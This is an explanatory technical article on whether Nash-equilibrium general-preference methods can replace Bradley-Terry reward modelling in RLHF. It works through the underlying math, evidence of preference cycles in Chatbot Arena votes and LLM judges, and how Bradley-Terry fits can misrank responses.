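# Can general-preference methods replace Bradley-Terry-based RLHF? The empirical evidence

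## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes and what general-preference methods change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, mostly to improve style, helpfulness and other qualities that people recognise easily but can't write down as a rule. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every item a single score, and the gap between two scores determines how often a judge will prefer one item to the other.

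Since about 2023, some researchers have argued that a single score is too crude to represent human preferences, and have proposed training methods that do not use one. It is hard to test whether these methods produce better language models, because they usually differ from the older methods in more than the formula.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The training data is a set of comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller picks the polite one, and the dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but usually not how much better the chosen one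 was.

The next step turns these choices into a reward model, a network that gives one response one score. Write r(y) for the score of response y, with the prompt held fixed and left out of the notation. The BT model assumes that

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of log 9, about 2.2, gives 90%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

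Zeng and colleagues give one justification for this form. Suppose a judge perceives each response's true score plus a random error, and picks the response that seems to score higher. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of each choice matches the BT formula exactly. The model can therefore account for judges who change their minds from one day to the next, but it assumes that a response's strength doesn't depend on which response it is compared with.

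To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train the network to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset, which maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices under the BT model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that most practitioners make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

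Now the language model itself can train against the scores. In this setting it goes by the name of policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses. Chasing the score alone is risky, since the reward model is only a proxy and will overrate some bad responses. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average of r(y) over responses drawn from π, minus τ·KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient τ (many papers write β) sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref.

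This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average, so that the objective becomes the average of r(y) − τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses, which makes π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ)/Z a proper probability distribution. A little rearranging shows that the objective equals τ·log Z minus τ times the KL divergence between π and that distribution. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments match. So the best policy is

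π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, or for short π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/τ).

In theory, training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Computing the new probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so real training runs only approximate them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that runs the formula backwards. Solve for the score and you get r(y) = τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ·log Z. Substitute that into the BT model, and Z cancels because only differences matter:

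P(y preferred to y') = σ(τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ·log(π(y')/π_ref(y'))).

Every term on the right is a probability that the language model can compute, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons with the same log-likelihood loss. They don't need a separate reward model or sampling during training.

DPO still relies on the BT model. Lambert stresses that it fits a reward model, only an implicit one. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues explain that RLHF makes two approximations. It replaces pairwise preferences with pointwise scores, and it assumes that a reward model generalizes to responses unlike those it was trained on. DPO avoids the second by not training a separate reward model, but it still uses pointwise scores.

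### Three responses that no single score can rank

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. Under the BT model, a response wins more than half the time only if its score is higher, so the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). No scores can satisfy this, so a bigger network or more data won't help.

A cycle like this doesn't require anyone to be irrational. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) build one from three people who each have consistent preferences. They rank three responses in different orders: C, A, B for the first person, B, C, A for the second, and A, B, C for the third. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats it as a basic hazard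 of averaging many people's preferences. The example doesn't show how strongly such cycles appear in real votes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for them in votes between chatbots and warns that pooling prompts and annotators can itself create them.

The BT model also requires more than the absence of cycles. Because score differences add, odds multiply when comparisons are chained. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and B to C 90% of the time, the model predicts odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, or 98.8%. If the true figure is 90%, the preferences contain no cycle, but the BT model is still wrong. Evidence that preferences are transitive therefore doesn't establish that the BT model holds.

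### General preference models and the Nash policy

A general preference model takes two responses and returns P(y preferred to y') directly, without giving each response a score. The only constraint is that P(y preferred to y') and P(y' preferred to y) add up to 1. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, then refining it on human comparisons with ordinary supervised learning.

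This complicates the next stage of training. With scores, the policy could be trained to produce high-scoring responses. In a cycle, every response loses to another, so there may be no best response to aim for. Munos and colleagues instead use a target from game theory, the Nash policy. P(π preferred to π') is the probability that a response drawn from policy π beats one drawn from π'. Two players each pick a policy, and each player's payoff is their own policy's win rate. A Nash policy has the highest possible win rate against its strongest opponent. Every policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so none can guarantee more than half, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that some policy does guarantee half. Therefore, no policy beats a Nash policy more than 50% of the time.

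For the cycle above, the only Nash policy gives each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Response A beats B with probability 2/3, loses to C with probability 2/3, and ties with itself, so its win rate against the policy is 1/2 + (b − c)/6. Similarly, the win rate is 1/2 + (c − a)/6 for B and 1/2 + (a − b)/6 for C. Under a Nash policy, none of these can exceed one half, so b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b, which means all three probabilities are equal.

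In a lopsided cycle of three responses, where each beats one rival and loses to the other, the Nash policy still mixes all three. It plays each response in proportion to the winning margin between the other two. Munos and colleagues solve a case of this kind. In one instance, A beats B and B beats C 67.7% of the time, while C beats A 64.7% of the time. The Nash policy plays A and C about 35.3% of the time each, and B 29.3%. A BT reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs scores A very slightly above the others, so a policy that simply maximises the score outputs A every time, though C usually beats it. If the population shifts slightly the other way, the score-maximising policy switches to C every time, whereas the Nash shares barely change.

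Munos and colleagues take this as a sign that the Nash policy better respects the diversity of human preferences. That may be so, but whether a random draw from three contested answers serves people better than one fixed answer is partly a value judgement. The abrupt switch also depends on training without a KL penalty. The fitted scores here differ by only a few hundredths, so with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, reward training would settle on roughly 47% A, 32% B and 21% C, and these shares would shift smoothly as the population changed.

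The same solution also appears in social choice theory. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that voting rules called maximal lotteries use the same worst-case reasoning to choose a random mixture of candidates, and spread the probability over several candidates when majority preferences form a cycle.

### What the KL penalty does to the comparison

If the BT model holds exactly and there is no KL penalty, switching to the Nash objective gains nothing. Let y_max be the response with the highest score. Its win rate against any other response y is σ(r(y_max) − r(y)), which is at least one half because r(y_max) ≥ r(y). The same bound holds against any mixture of responses, so always answering with y_max is a Nash policy. Score maximisation produces the same policy. The argument requires only that some response wins at least half the time against every rival, which is a weaker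 condition than the full BT model.

That agreement is fragile. Munos and colleagues construct three responses that fit the BT model perfectly, with scores of 0 for y1, log 9 for y2 and log 2 for y3, and then allow only policies that give y1 exactly twice as often as y2. The highest average score now comes from giving y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third, which earns 0.73 against 0.69 for y3 alone. Yet y3 alone narrowly beats that mixture, winning 50 comparisons out of 99. Winning by a large margin adds a lot to a response's average score but much less to its win rate, which can't go above 100%.

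A KL penalty acts as a soft restriction of this kind. In the penalised game, each player's payoff is their win rate minus τ times the KL divergence of their own policy from π_ref, plus τ times the opponent's divergence. Hold the opponent's policy π' fixed. The other player then faces the RLHF problem from before, with P(y preferred to π') standing where r(y) stood, so the same algebra yields a best reply proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y preferred to π')/τ). The game treats both players alike, and at equilibrium they play the same policy. The Nash policy of the penalised game therefore satisfies

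π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y preferred to π)/τ).

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, give this derivation in full, and Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, identify this equilibrium as the common target of Nash-MD, IPO-MD, EGPO and related methods. Because π appears on both sides of the equation, the algorithms can't solve for it directly and have to approach it iteratively. Theorists measure their progress with the duality gap, which is the highest payoff any opponent could get against the current policy minus the lowest payoff an opponent could hold that policy to. The gap is zero only at the equilibrium.

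The two formulas differ in the exponent. One uses a score, which can be any number, and the other uses a win rate, which stays between 0 and 1. For example, suppose there are only two responses, which can't form a cycle. Judges prefer the better one with probability p, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The BT score difference is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so reward training makes the better response exp(log-odds/τ) times as likely as the other. For the Nash policy, the two win rates differ by p − 1/2 whatever the policy's mix, so the ratio is exp((p − 1/2)/τ).

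| Judges prefer the better response | Its share after reward training, τ = 1 | Its share in the Nash policy, τ = 1 | Its share after reward training, τ = 0.1 | Its share in the Nash policy, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 52.5% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 59.9% | over 99.99% | 98.2% |
| 99% of the time | 99% | 62.0% | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

With τ = 1, the Nash share can't exceed 62.3%, however lopsided the votes. With any number of responses, the penalised Nash policy can raise the probability of one response relative to another by at most a factor of exp(1/τ) compared with the reference policy, while reward training has no such limit.

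Near-ties are probably the more important case for experiments. When p is close to one half, the log-odds are about 4(p − 1/2), so reward training at a given τ pushes the policy roughly as hard as the Nash objective does at τ/4. Using the same τ for both methods therefore constrains the policy less under reward training. If one method then wins, this difference in regularization may be the only reason.

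Methods that don't involve a game also differ in whether they use log-odds or probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define a family of objectives that maximise an increasing function of the preference probability, minus a KL penalty. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), choosing the log-odds as the function recovers DPO's solution, provided the BT model holds. Using the probability itself gives IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which doesn't need the BT model. The choice matters most when every recorded vote on a pair goes the same way, because the log-odds are then infinite and no finite penalty can restrain the policy, whereas the probability is at most 1.

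### What a "general-preference method" may change

The label "general-preference method" covers changes to three separate parts of training. The first is the preference model, which either assigns scores, as in BT, or compares responses in pairs and can represent cyclic preferences. The second is the objective, which is either to maximise a score or to find a Nash policy. The third is the training procedure, above all whether the model trains on comparisons between its own current responses (on-policy data) and repeats the process over several rounds.

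These parts can easily be changed separately. A researcher can compute σ(r(y) − r(y')) from an ordinary BT reward model and use it in a Nash algorithm, which changes the objective but not the preference model. Or they can use a pairwise model to choose the winners and train on those pairs with plain DPO, in which case the labels can contain cycles that the policy's implicit scores can't represent. Running DPO repeatedly on fresh samples changes only the procedure. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sort the field in a similar way, by preference model, regularisation and data distribution. However, they put Nash methods in the preference-model category, which hides the case of a Nash algorithm running on BT scores.

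The training procedure is a particularly plausible alternative explanation for a win, because there is independent reason to expect fresh samples to help. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that such offline methods need data covering everything the policy might produce, while methods that generate their own samples need data covering only what the best policy would produce. Lambert reports that DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several controlled comparisons, and says the lack of fresh samples is one likely reason. Many Nash algorithms draw fresh responses at every step. Comparing one of them with a single offline run of DPO tests the new objective and the fresh data together, so a win could come entirely from the data.

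A fair test has to vary these changes one at a time, with the same starting model, prompts and sampling budget, and with τ tuned separately for each method. The training labels also need to come from the same preference source, since a stronger judge can improve a model under any objective. Munos and colleagues say their own experiments don't meet this demanding standard. Their Nash runs used a preference model and their RLHF baseline used a reward model, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from the quality of those two models. The effects may also be small. Lambert thinks that, across DPO's many variants, including a Nash-inspired one, the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data.

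### The benchmarks

Most of the results are scores on a few public benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the trained model answers a set of instructions, and a strong language model acting as judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The benchmark reports a win rate and a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which uses a regression to adjust for answer length because judge models tend to favour longer answers. Arena-Hard also uses a judge and a baseline, but its prompts are harder ones from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. In MT-Bench, the model answers a question and a follow-up, and the judge usually grades each answer out of ten.

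RewardBench tests a reward model or preference model before any policy has trained on it. It measures how often the model ranks the better of two answers higher, using pairs where the better answer is already known. Testing whether a policy trained on the model's judgements improves requires a further experiment.

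## Whether human votes fit a single score

A preference model that can represent cycles is useful only if real preferences differ enough from the BT model to matter. The public votes on Chatbot Arena are one of the few ways to check this. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing tests whether one score per chatbot can account for those votes.

### Adding up log-odds around a loop

The test works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equal score differences under the BT model. Write ℓ(A,B) for the log-odds that people prefer A to B. If the model holds, adding them up around a loop gives

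ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero, and the same goes for longer loops. The converse also holds, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the items. We can give one item a score of 0 and score every other item by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the first. If every loop sums to zero, all chains from an item give it the same score, and the resulting scores reproduce every log-odds exactly. The BT model therefore fits a set of preference probabilities if and only if every loop sums to zero.

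The sum can be non-zero even when there is no cycle in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time. The loop sums to log 9 + log 9 − log 9, or about 2.2, even though A is plainly the favourite. Xing uses "cyclic" for anything that the scores can't reproduce, including cases like this one. Finding a cyclic component in the Arena votes therefore doesn't mean that majority preferences between chatbots form a cycle.

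To measure the size of the problem, Xing splits the log-odds of each pair into a score part and a cyclic part. The score part is the difference between the two items' scores, which are fitted to the observed log-odds by least squares, with each pair weighted by its share of the votes. The cyclic part is the remainder. The weighted sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the original log-odds, so the cyclic part can be expressed as a share of the total.

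In the 90% example, with equal weights, the best-fitting score gaps are 1.46 for A over B, 1.46 for B over C and 2.93 for A over C. Each differs from the observed 2.20 by 0.73, so the cyclic share is (0.73/2.20)², or 11%. In a symmetric rock-paper-scissors cycle, the best-fitting scores are all equal and the cyclic share is 100%.

### What the Arena votes show

The public dataset contains 57,477 battles between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties (31% of battles) and kept the pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. Xing then kept the largest group of models connected by those pairs, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, or about 200 votes per pair. The BT model has 31 free parameters here, because only the differences between the 32 scores matter. That leaves 43 independent ways for the 74 log-odds to depart from the model.

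The cyclic share of the observed log-odds was 4.2%. Some of this must be noise, because a pair that truly splits 50–50 will often come out at 53–47 after 200 votes. To estimate how much, Xing ran a parametric bootstrap, fitting the BT model to the votes, simulating the same number of votes on each pair from the fitted probabilities, and recomputing the cyclic share. The simulated share averaged 2.5% over 2,000 simulations and stayed below 3.5% in 95% of them. About one simulation in 125 reached the observed value (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test comparing the BT fit with a model that fits a separate probability for each pair gave a similar result (p = 0.007).

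One score per model leaves out very little about how people vote. The best-fitting scores predict votes worse than each pair's own observed frequency by 0.0034 bits per comparison, and most of that gap is noise. After correcting for noise, the estimated misfit is about 0.0013 bits, roughly the same as the error from predicting 52% for a pair that really splits 50–50.

An error of two percentage points would be undetectable on any single pair, where 200 votes give a standard error of about 3.5 points. The test can detect it because it pools 74 pairs. More votes would lower the p-value further without making the misfit any larger. A general preference model that knew only which two chatbots were competing could predict these votes better than the BT model by at most about 0.0013 bits.

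The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than p = 0.008 makes it look. The excess remains significant whether the cut-off for including a pair is 50 votes (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But counting each tie as half a win for both sides weakens it to p = 0.06, and it loses significance altogether when the cut-off also admits sparsely compared pairs. Xing attributes this to dilution by uninformative votes. That could be right, but anyone who considers a tie a real judgement has weaker grounds for rejecting the BT model here.

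A bigger limitation is that the test compares chatbots, while a reward model scores individual responses. Suppose people rank three chatbots A > B > C on coding prompts, B > C > A on writing and C > A > B on mathematics. Pooled in equal numbers, these votes form a cycle, yet on any one prompt a single score per response fits perfectly. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so this kind of cycle wouldn't cause it any misfit. Pooling can also hide cycles, because if the responses to two prompts cycle in opposite directions, the cycles cancel in the totals. The misfit for a reward model could therefore be smaller or larger than the Arena figure of 0.0013 bits.

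Xing split the votes by type of prompt. On coding prompts the cyclic share was 8.1%, against 4.5% expected from noise. On creative prompts it was 4.1% against 2.9%, and on mathematics there was no excess. If the excess came only from mixing different kinds of prompt, it should have shrunk within each kind, but for coding it grew. However, each category has too few votes for a firm conclusion (p = 0.088 for coding).

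Xing favors the explanation that people notice the difference between two answers more easily in some pairs than in others. This uneven attention inflates some log-odds and shrinks others, so they no longer sum to zero around a loop of comparisons. The explanation fits the ordering, since coding answers are hard to check, but the votes aren't enough to confirm it. If it is right, the cyclic component is partly measurement error, and reproducing it doesn't bring a model closer to what people would want on reflection.

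### Consistent people, cyclic totals

Pooling over people is harder to avoid than pooling over prompts, because a standard reward model isn't given the voter's identity. The earlier example of three voters with rotated rankings assumed that each voter is certain. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a more realistic setup, in which each annotator follows the BT model with their own private scores and the training data reflect the average across annotators.

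Suppose three voters score A, B and C. The first gives them 2, 1 and 0, the second 0, 2 and 1, and the third 1, 0 and 2.

| Voter | Chance of preferring A to B | Chance of preferring B to C | Chance of preferring C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| Second | 12% | 73% | 73% |
| Third | 73% | 12% | 73% |
| Average | 52.7% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

Every voter fits the BT model perfectly, but their pooled votes form a cycle. The cycle is much weaker than any one voter's preferences, which may be one reason pooled data show so little cycling. Doubling all the scores raises the three averages to 59%. As the voters approach certainty, the averages approach two thirds. Dong and colleagues compute a loop sum of 3 log 2, or about 2.1, for that limiting case.

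If each person ranks the options consistently, the three preferences in a symmetric cycle can each hold at most two thirds of the time. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities, averaged over any number of rankings, can't add up to more than 2. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A 70% of the time each, the probabilities would add up to 2.1, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

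Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a single person's preferences can be cyclic. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly bigger prize and slightly worse odds than the last. Some people chose the bigger prize when the odds were nearly the same but the better odds when comparing the first and last gambles, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had screened volunteers for this tendency beforehand, so the experiment is better evidence that such people exist than that they are common.

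Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober replied in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that one person who changes their mind between trials resembles a crowd of voters. The person's ranking may be consistent at every moment even if their choices, added up over many trials, form a cycle. The bound of 2 tests this explanation, and most of the choice data examined in the paper were compatible with the bound.

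A reward model that assigns a single score cannot fit cyclic preferences, whichever side is right about their source, but the source affects which remedies could work. If cycles come mostly from pooling people who are each consistent, separate scores for different groups would also remove them, so a general preference model is only one option.

Some evidence suggests that pooling alone is enough to make real preference data depart from the BT model. Dong and colleagues took people's joke ratings and sushi rankings, in which each person's preferences are transitive by construction, and combined them into average preferences. When they let the reward model distinguish more items, the error that no choice of scores could remove increased. However, that error includes every departure from the BT model, not only majority cycles.

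### Cycles in AI judges

Much of the feedback in training now comes from language models acting as judges. They are easier to test than people because a researcher can have the same judge compare every pair in a set, as many times as needed. As a baseline, a judge that chose at random would produce a cycle on 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

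*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to compare chatbot answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used four models to compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used long answers to questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

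| Judge | What it compared | Share of triples that are cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Summaries, for coherence | 0.8% | Gupta and Kumar |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries, for coherence | 1.4% | Gupta and Kumar |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Summaries, for coherence | 2.2% | Gupta and Kumar |
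| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Summaries, for coherence | 4.1% | Gupta and Kumar |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Long answers | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

The rates aren't comparable across sources. Jahan and colleagues, for example, leave out triples in which one answer has already won both of its comparisons, which raises their rates. Still, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is barely distinguishable from a coin flip's, and the others are well below that.

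Gupta and Kumar stress the more alarming finding that between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle when the judges assessed coherence, and up to 67% did for fluency. These rates are high largely because eight summaries make 56 triples, so a judge that is inconsistent on only 1% of them will still leave a cycle in many documents. The cycles also did little damage to the overall ranking. For all four judges, BT scores agreed with the human ranking exactly as well as plain win rates did. A method that removes the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible agreed better for one judge, worse for another and equally well for the other two.

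Cycles become more common when the answers are close in quality. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was 4.0% when the three chatbots differed clearly and 8.5% when they were similar. This is a problem for on-policy training, where all the responses come from one model and are likely to be close in quality.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, imitated that situation by taking six answers per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash. The 13 judges they tested were about 200% more inconsistent on these than on answers from six models of very different strength. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. The paper's measures also count verdicts that change when the two answers swap places, so that figure isn't a cycle rate. Human evaluators did no better, giving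 contradictory verdicts on a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, come closest to the conditions of training. They drew several responses to each of 100 prompts from one 7-billion-parameter model and had Qwen3-14B compare them in both orders, averaging five queries. The judge's preferences often contained a cycle once there were enough responses. They also found prompts on which no response beat all the others. The number of these prompts matters more than the number with cycles, because a response that beats all the others is a Nash policy by itself when there is no KL penalty, even if weaker responses form a cycle. Asking the judge about one checklist item at a time made both problems rarer but didn't eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues connect this to Tversky's work, since combining several criteria into one verdict is a known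 cause of cycles.

Position bias is a cruder source of cycles. A judge that always picks the answer it reads first will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, regardless of their quality. Xu and colleagues found that with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, answer order affected at least one of the three comparisons on over 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders cut non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with picking an order at random. Some cycles remained even on instructions where swapping the answers never changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict.

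Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between jokes, between cities by population, between isotopes by half-life, and between people to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. With the wording and order held fixed, every model still violated transitivity more than random noise around a single ranking could explain. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

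They apply Regenwetter's explanation to models, proposing that a model behaves like a mixture of several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. A mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. But this can't fully explain the excess violations, because the test also found them on the three of four tasks where a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B.

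A model that can represent cycles is useful only if the cycles reflect real preferences rather than bias. A general preference model trained on a position-biased judge can learn the bias as if it were a preference. A BT model cannot represent a cycle, which helps when the cycle is an error, although fitting the model to cyclic data can also distort the scores. *ELSPR* (2025) addresses the problem at its source by describing a way to filter cyclic preferences out of a judge's training data.

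Whether preferences fit a single score may matter less as models improve. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeatedly choose between two questions and answer the one they picked. More capable models produced fewer cycles (r = −0.67). These choices are about what to work on, so they are only indirect evidence about judging, but the trend is consistent with the gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

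Position bias again explains part of the trend. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. On a second set of choices, between professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, the same exclusion left a weak correlation that was not significant (r = −0.25, p = 0.42).

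## What a reward model learns when preferences do not fit one score

A developer can train a BT reward model on votes that no set of scores could produce. The loss still has a minimum, and the network gives every response a score. Those scores can rank the wrong response first, even when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

### A response that wins every comparison and comes second

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing constructs an example with three responses to one prompt. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Majorities therefore rank the responses A, B, C. But the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε instead of zero, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

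To find the best fit, set C's score to 0 and write x and y for the scores of A and B. Suppose the dataset contains each pair equally often. At the maximum of the likelihood, its derivatives with respect to x and y are zero:

[σ(ε) − σ(x − y)] + [σ(ε) − σ(x)] = 0

[σ(5ε) − σ(y)] − [σ(ε) − σ(x − y)] = 0

Each bracket is an observed probability minus the fitted one. Near zero, σ(z) is about 1/2 + z/4, so the conditions become 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so the reward model ranks B first.

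The reversal also occurs when ε isn't tiny. At ε = 0.4, the exact scores are 0.984 for A, 1.107 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Share of votes | BT prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A over C | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 75.2% |

The fit spreads the error evenly, at about 13 percentage points per pair. The A–B and A–C comparisons were the closest to a tie, and an error of this size is enough to flip A–B.

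With no KL penalty, reward training on these scores always outputs B, whereas the Nash policy always outputs A, because A beats both rivals. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, reward training gives B 77% of the time and A 23%, while the penalised Nash policy gives A 62%, B 31% and C 7%. Reward training favours B over A at any τ here, since B has the higher score. The Nash policy also slightly favours B over A once τ exceeds about 0.67, because the penalty keeps C common and B beats C more often than A does.

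The example also fits the BT model much less well than the Arena votes in the previous section. Its misfit at ε = 0.4 is about 0.06 bits per comparison, compared with an estimated 0.0013 bits for the Arena votes. A misfit as small as the Arena's can still reverse a ranking of this kind, but only with ε near 0.05. In that case A beats B 51% of the time, so choosing B is only slightly worse.

### The fit follows average win rates

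B comes first because it has the highest average win rate. It beats A 40.1% of the time and C 88.1% of the time, for an average of 64.1%. A averages 59.9% and C 26.0%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents a general theorem that when each response can have its own score, BT training ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the data, which voting theorists call the Borda rule.

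The proof uses the two conditions above, which require the observed and fitted probabilities to have the same average for each response. A response with a higher score has a higher fitted average when compared against the same set of responses, so the scores and the observed averages must rank the responses in the same order. The theorem assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution.

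Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the same fit as a projection. BT training finds the BT model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often the dataset compares it. With unlimited data, these weights don't matter if the preferences fit the BT model, but otherwise they can determine the ranking. In Xing's example at ε = 0.4, comparing A with B 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs is enough to put A first, even though the preferences are unchanged.

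Duplicates have a similar effect. If the dataset contains three nearly identical versions of C, B's average win rate rises to 76% while A's stays at 60%, so B's lead grows. This could realistically happen with language models, which often paraphrase one answer many times. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a proof that BT training is sensitive to such near-copies. It also reports a reweighted loss that fixes the problem, but the developer must first decide how to measure similarity. Without a KL penalty, exact copies don't affect the Nash policy's choice between distinct answers, but near-copies sometimes do.

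Real reward models also can't set each score freely, because the same parameters score every response. Improving the fit on one pair can therefore worsen it on another. The survey describes a result showing that, on some datasets, a trained reward model that is linear in fixed features ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. This can't happen if each score can be set freely. Richer features discard less information but, as with the joke and sushi data, can expose more disagreement that no score could fit. Dong and colleagues found that the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of feature dimensions.

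### When the winner in the labels does come first

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary data collection avoids the reversal. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different people can label different pairs, and the labels can contain cycles. Under this assumption, if one response beats all the others in the labels, BT training gives it the highest score, and if the labels form a complete ranking, it recovers that ranking.

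The reason is that every win rate is now either 0 or 1, so the average win rate just counts wins. Among n responses, one that beats all the others has n − 1 wins and each of its rivals has at most n − 2. (Strictly speaking, the likelihood has no finite maximum in this case, since raising the winner's score always improves the fit. The winner still comes out on top however far training goes in that direction.)

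A dataset with only two responses per prompt and a single label for each pair meets the assumption trivially. Xiao and colleagues point to OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. One person's ranking also meets the assumption, because it gives one label per pair and contains no cycles. But the theorem then guarantees only that the reward model recovers that labeller's favourite response, which may not be the population's.

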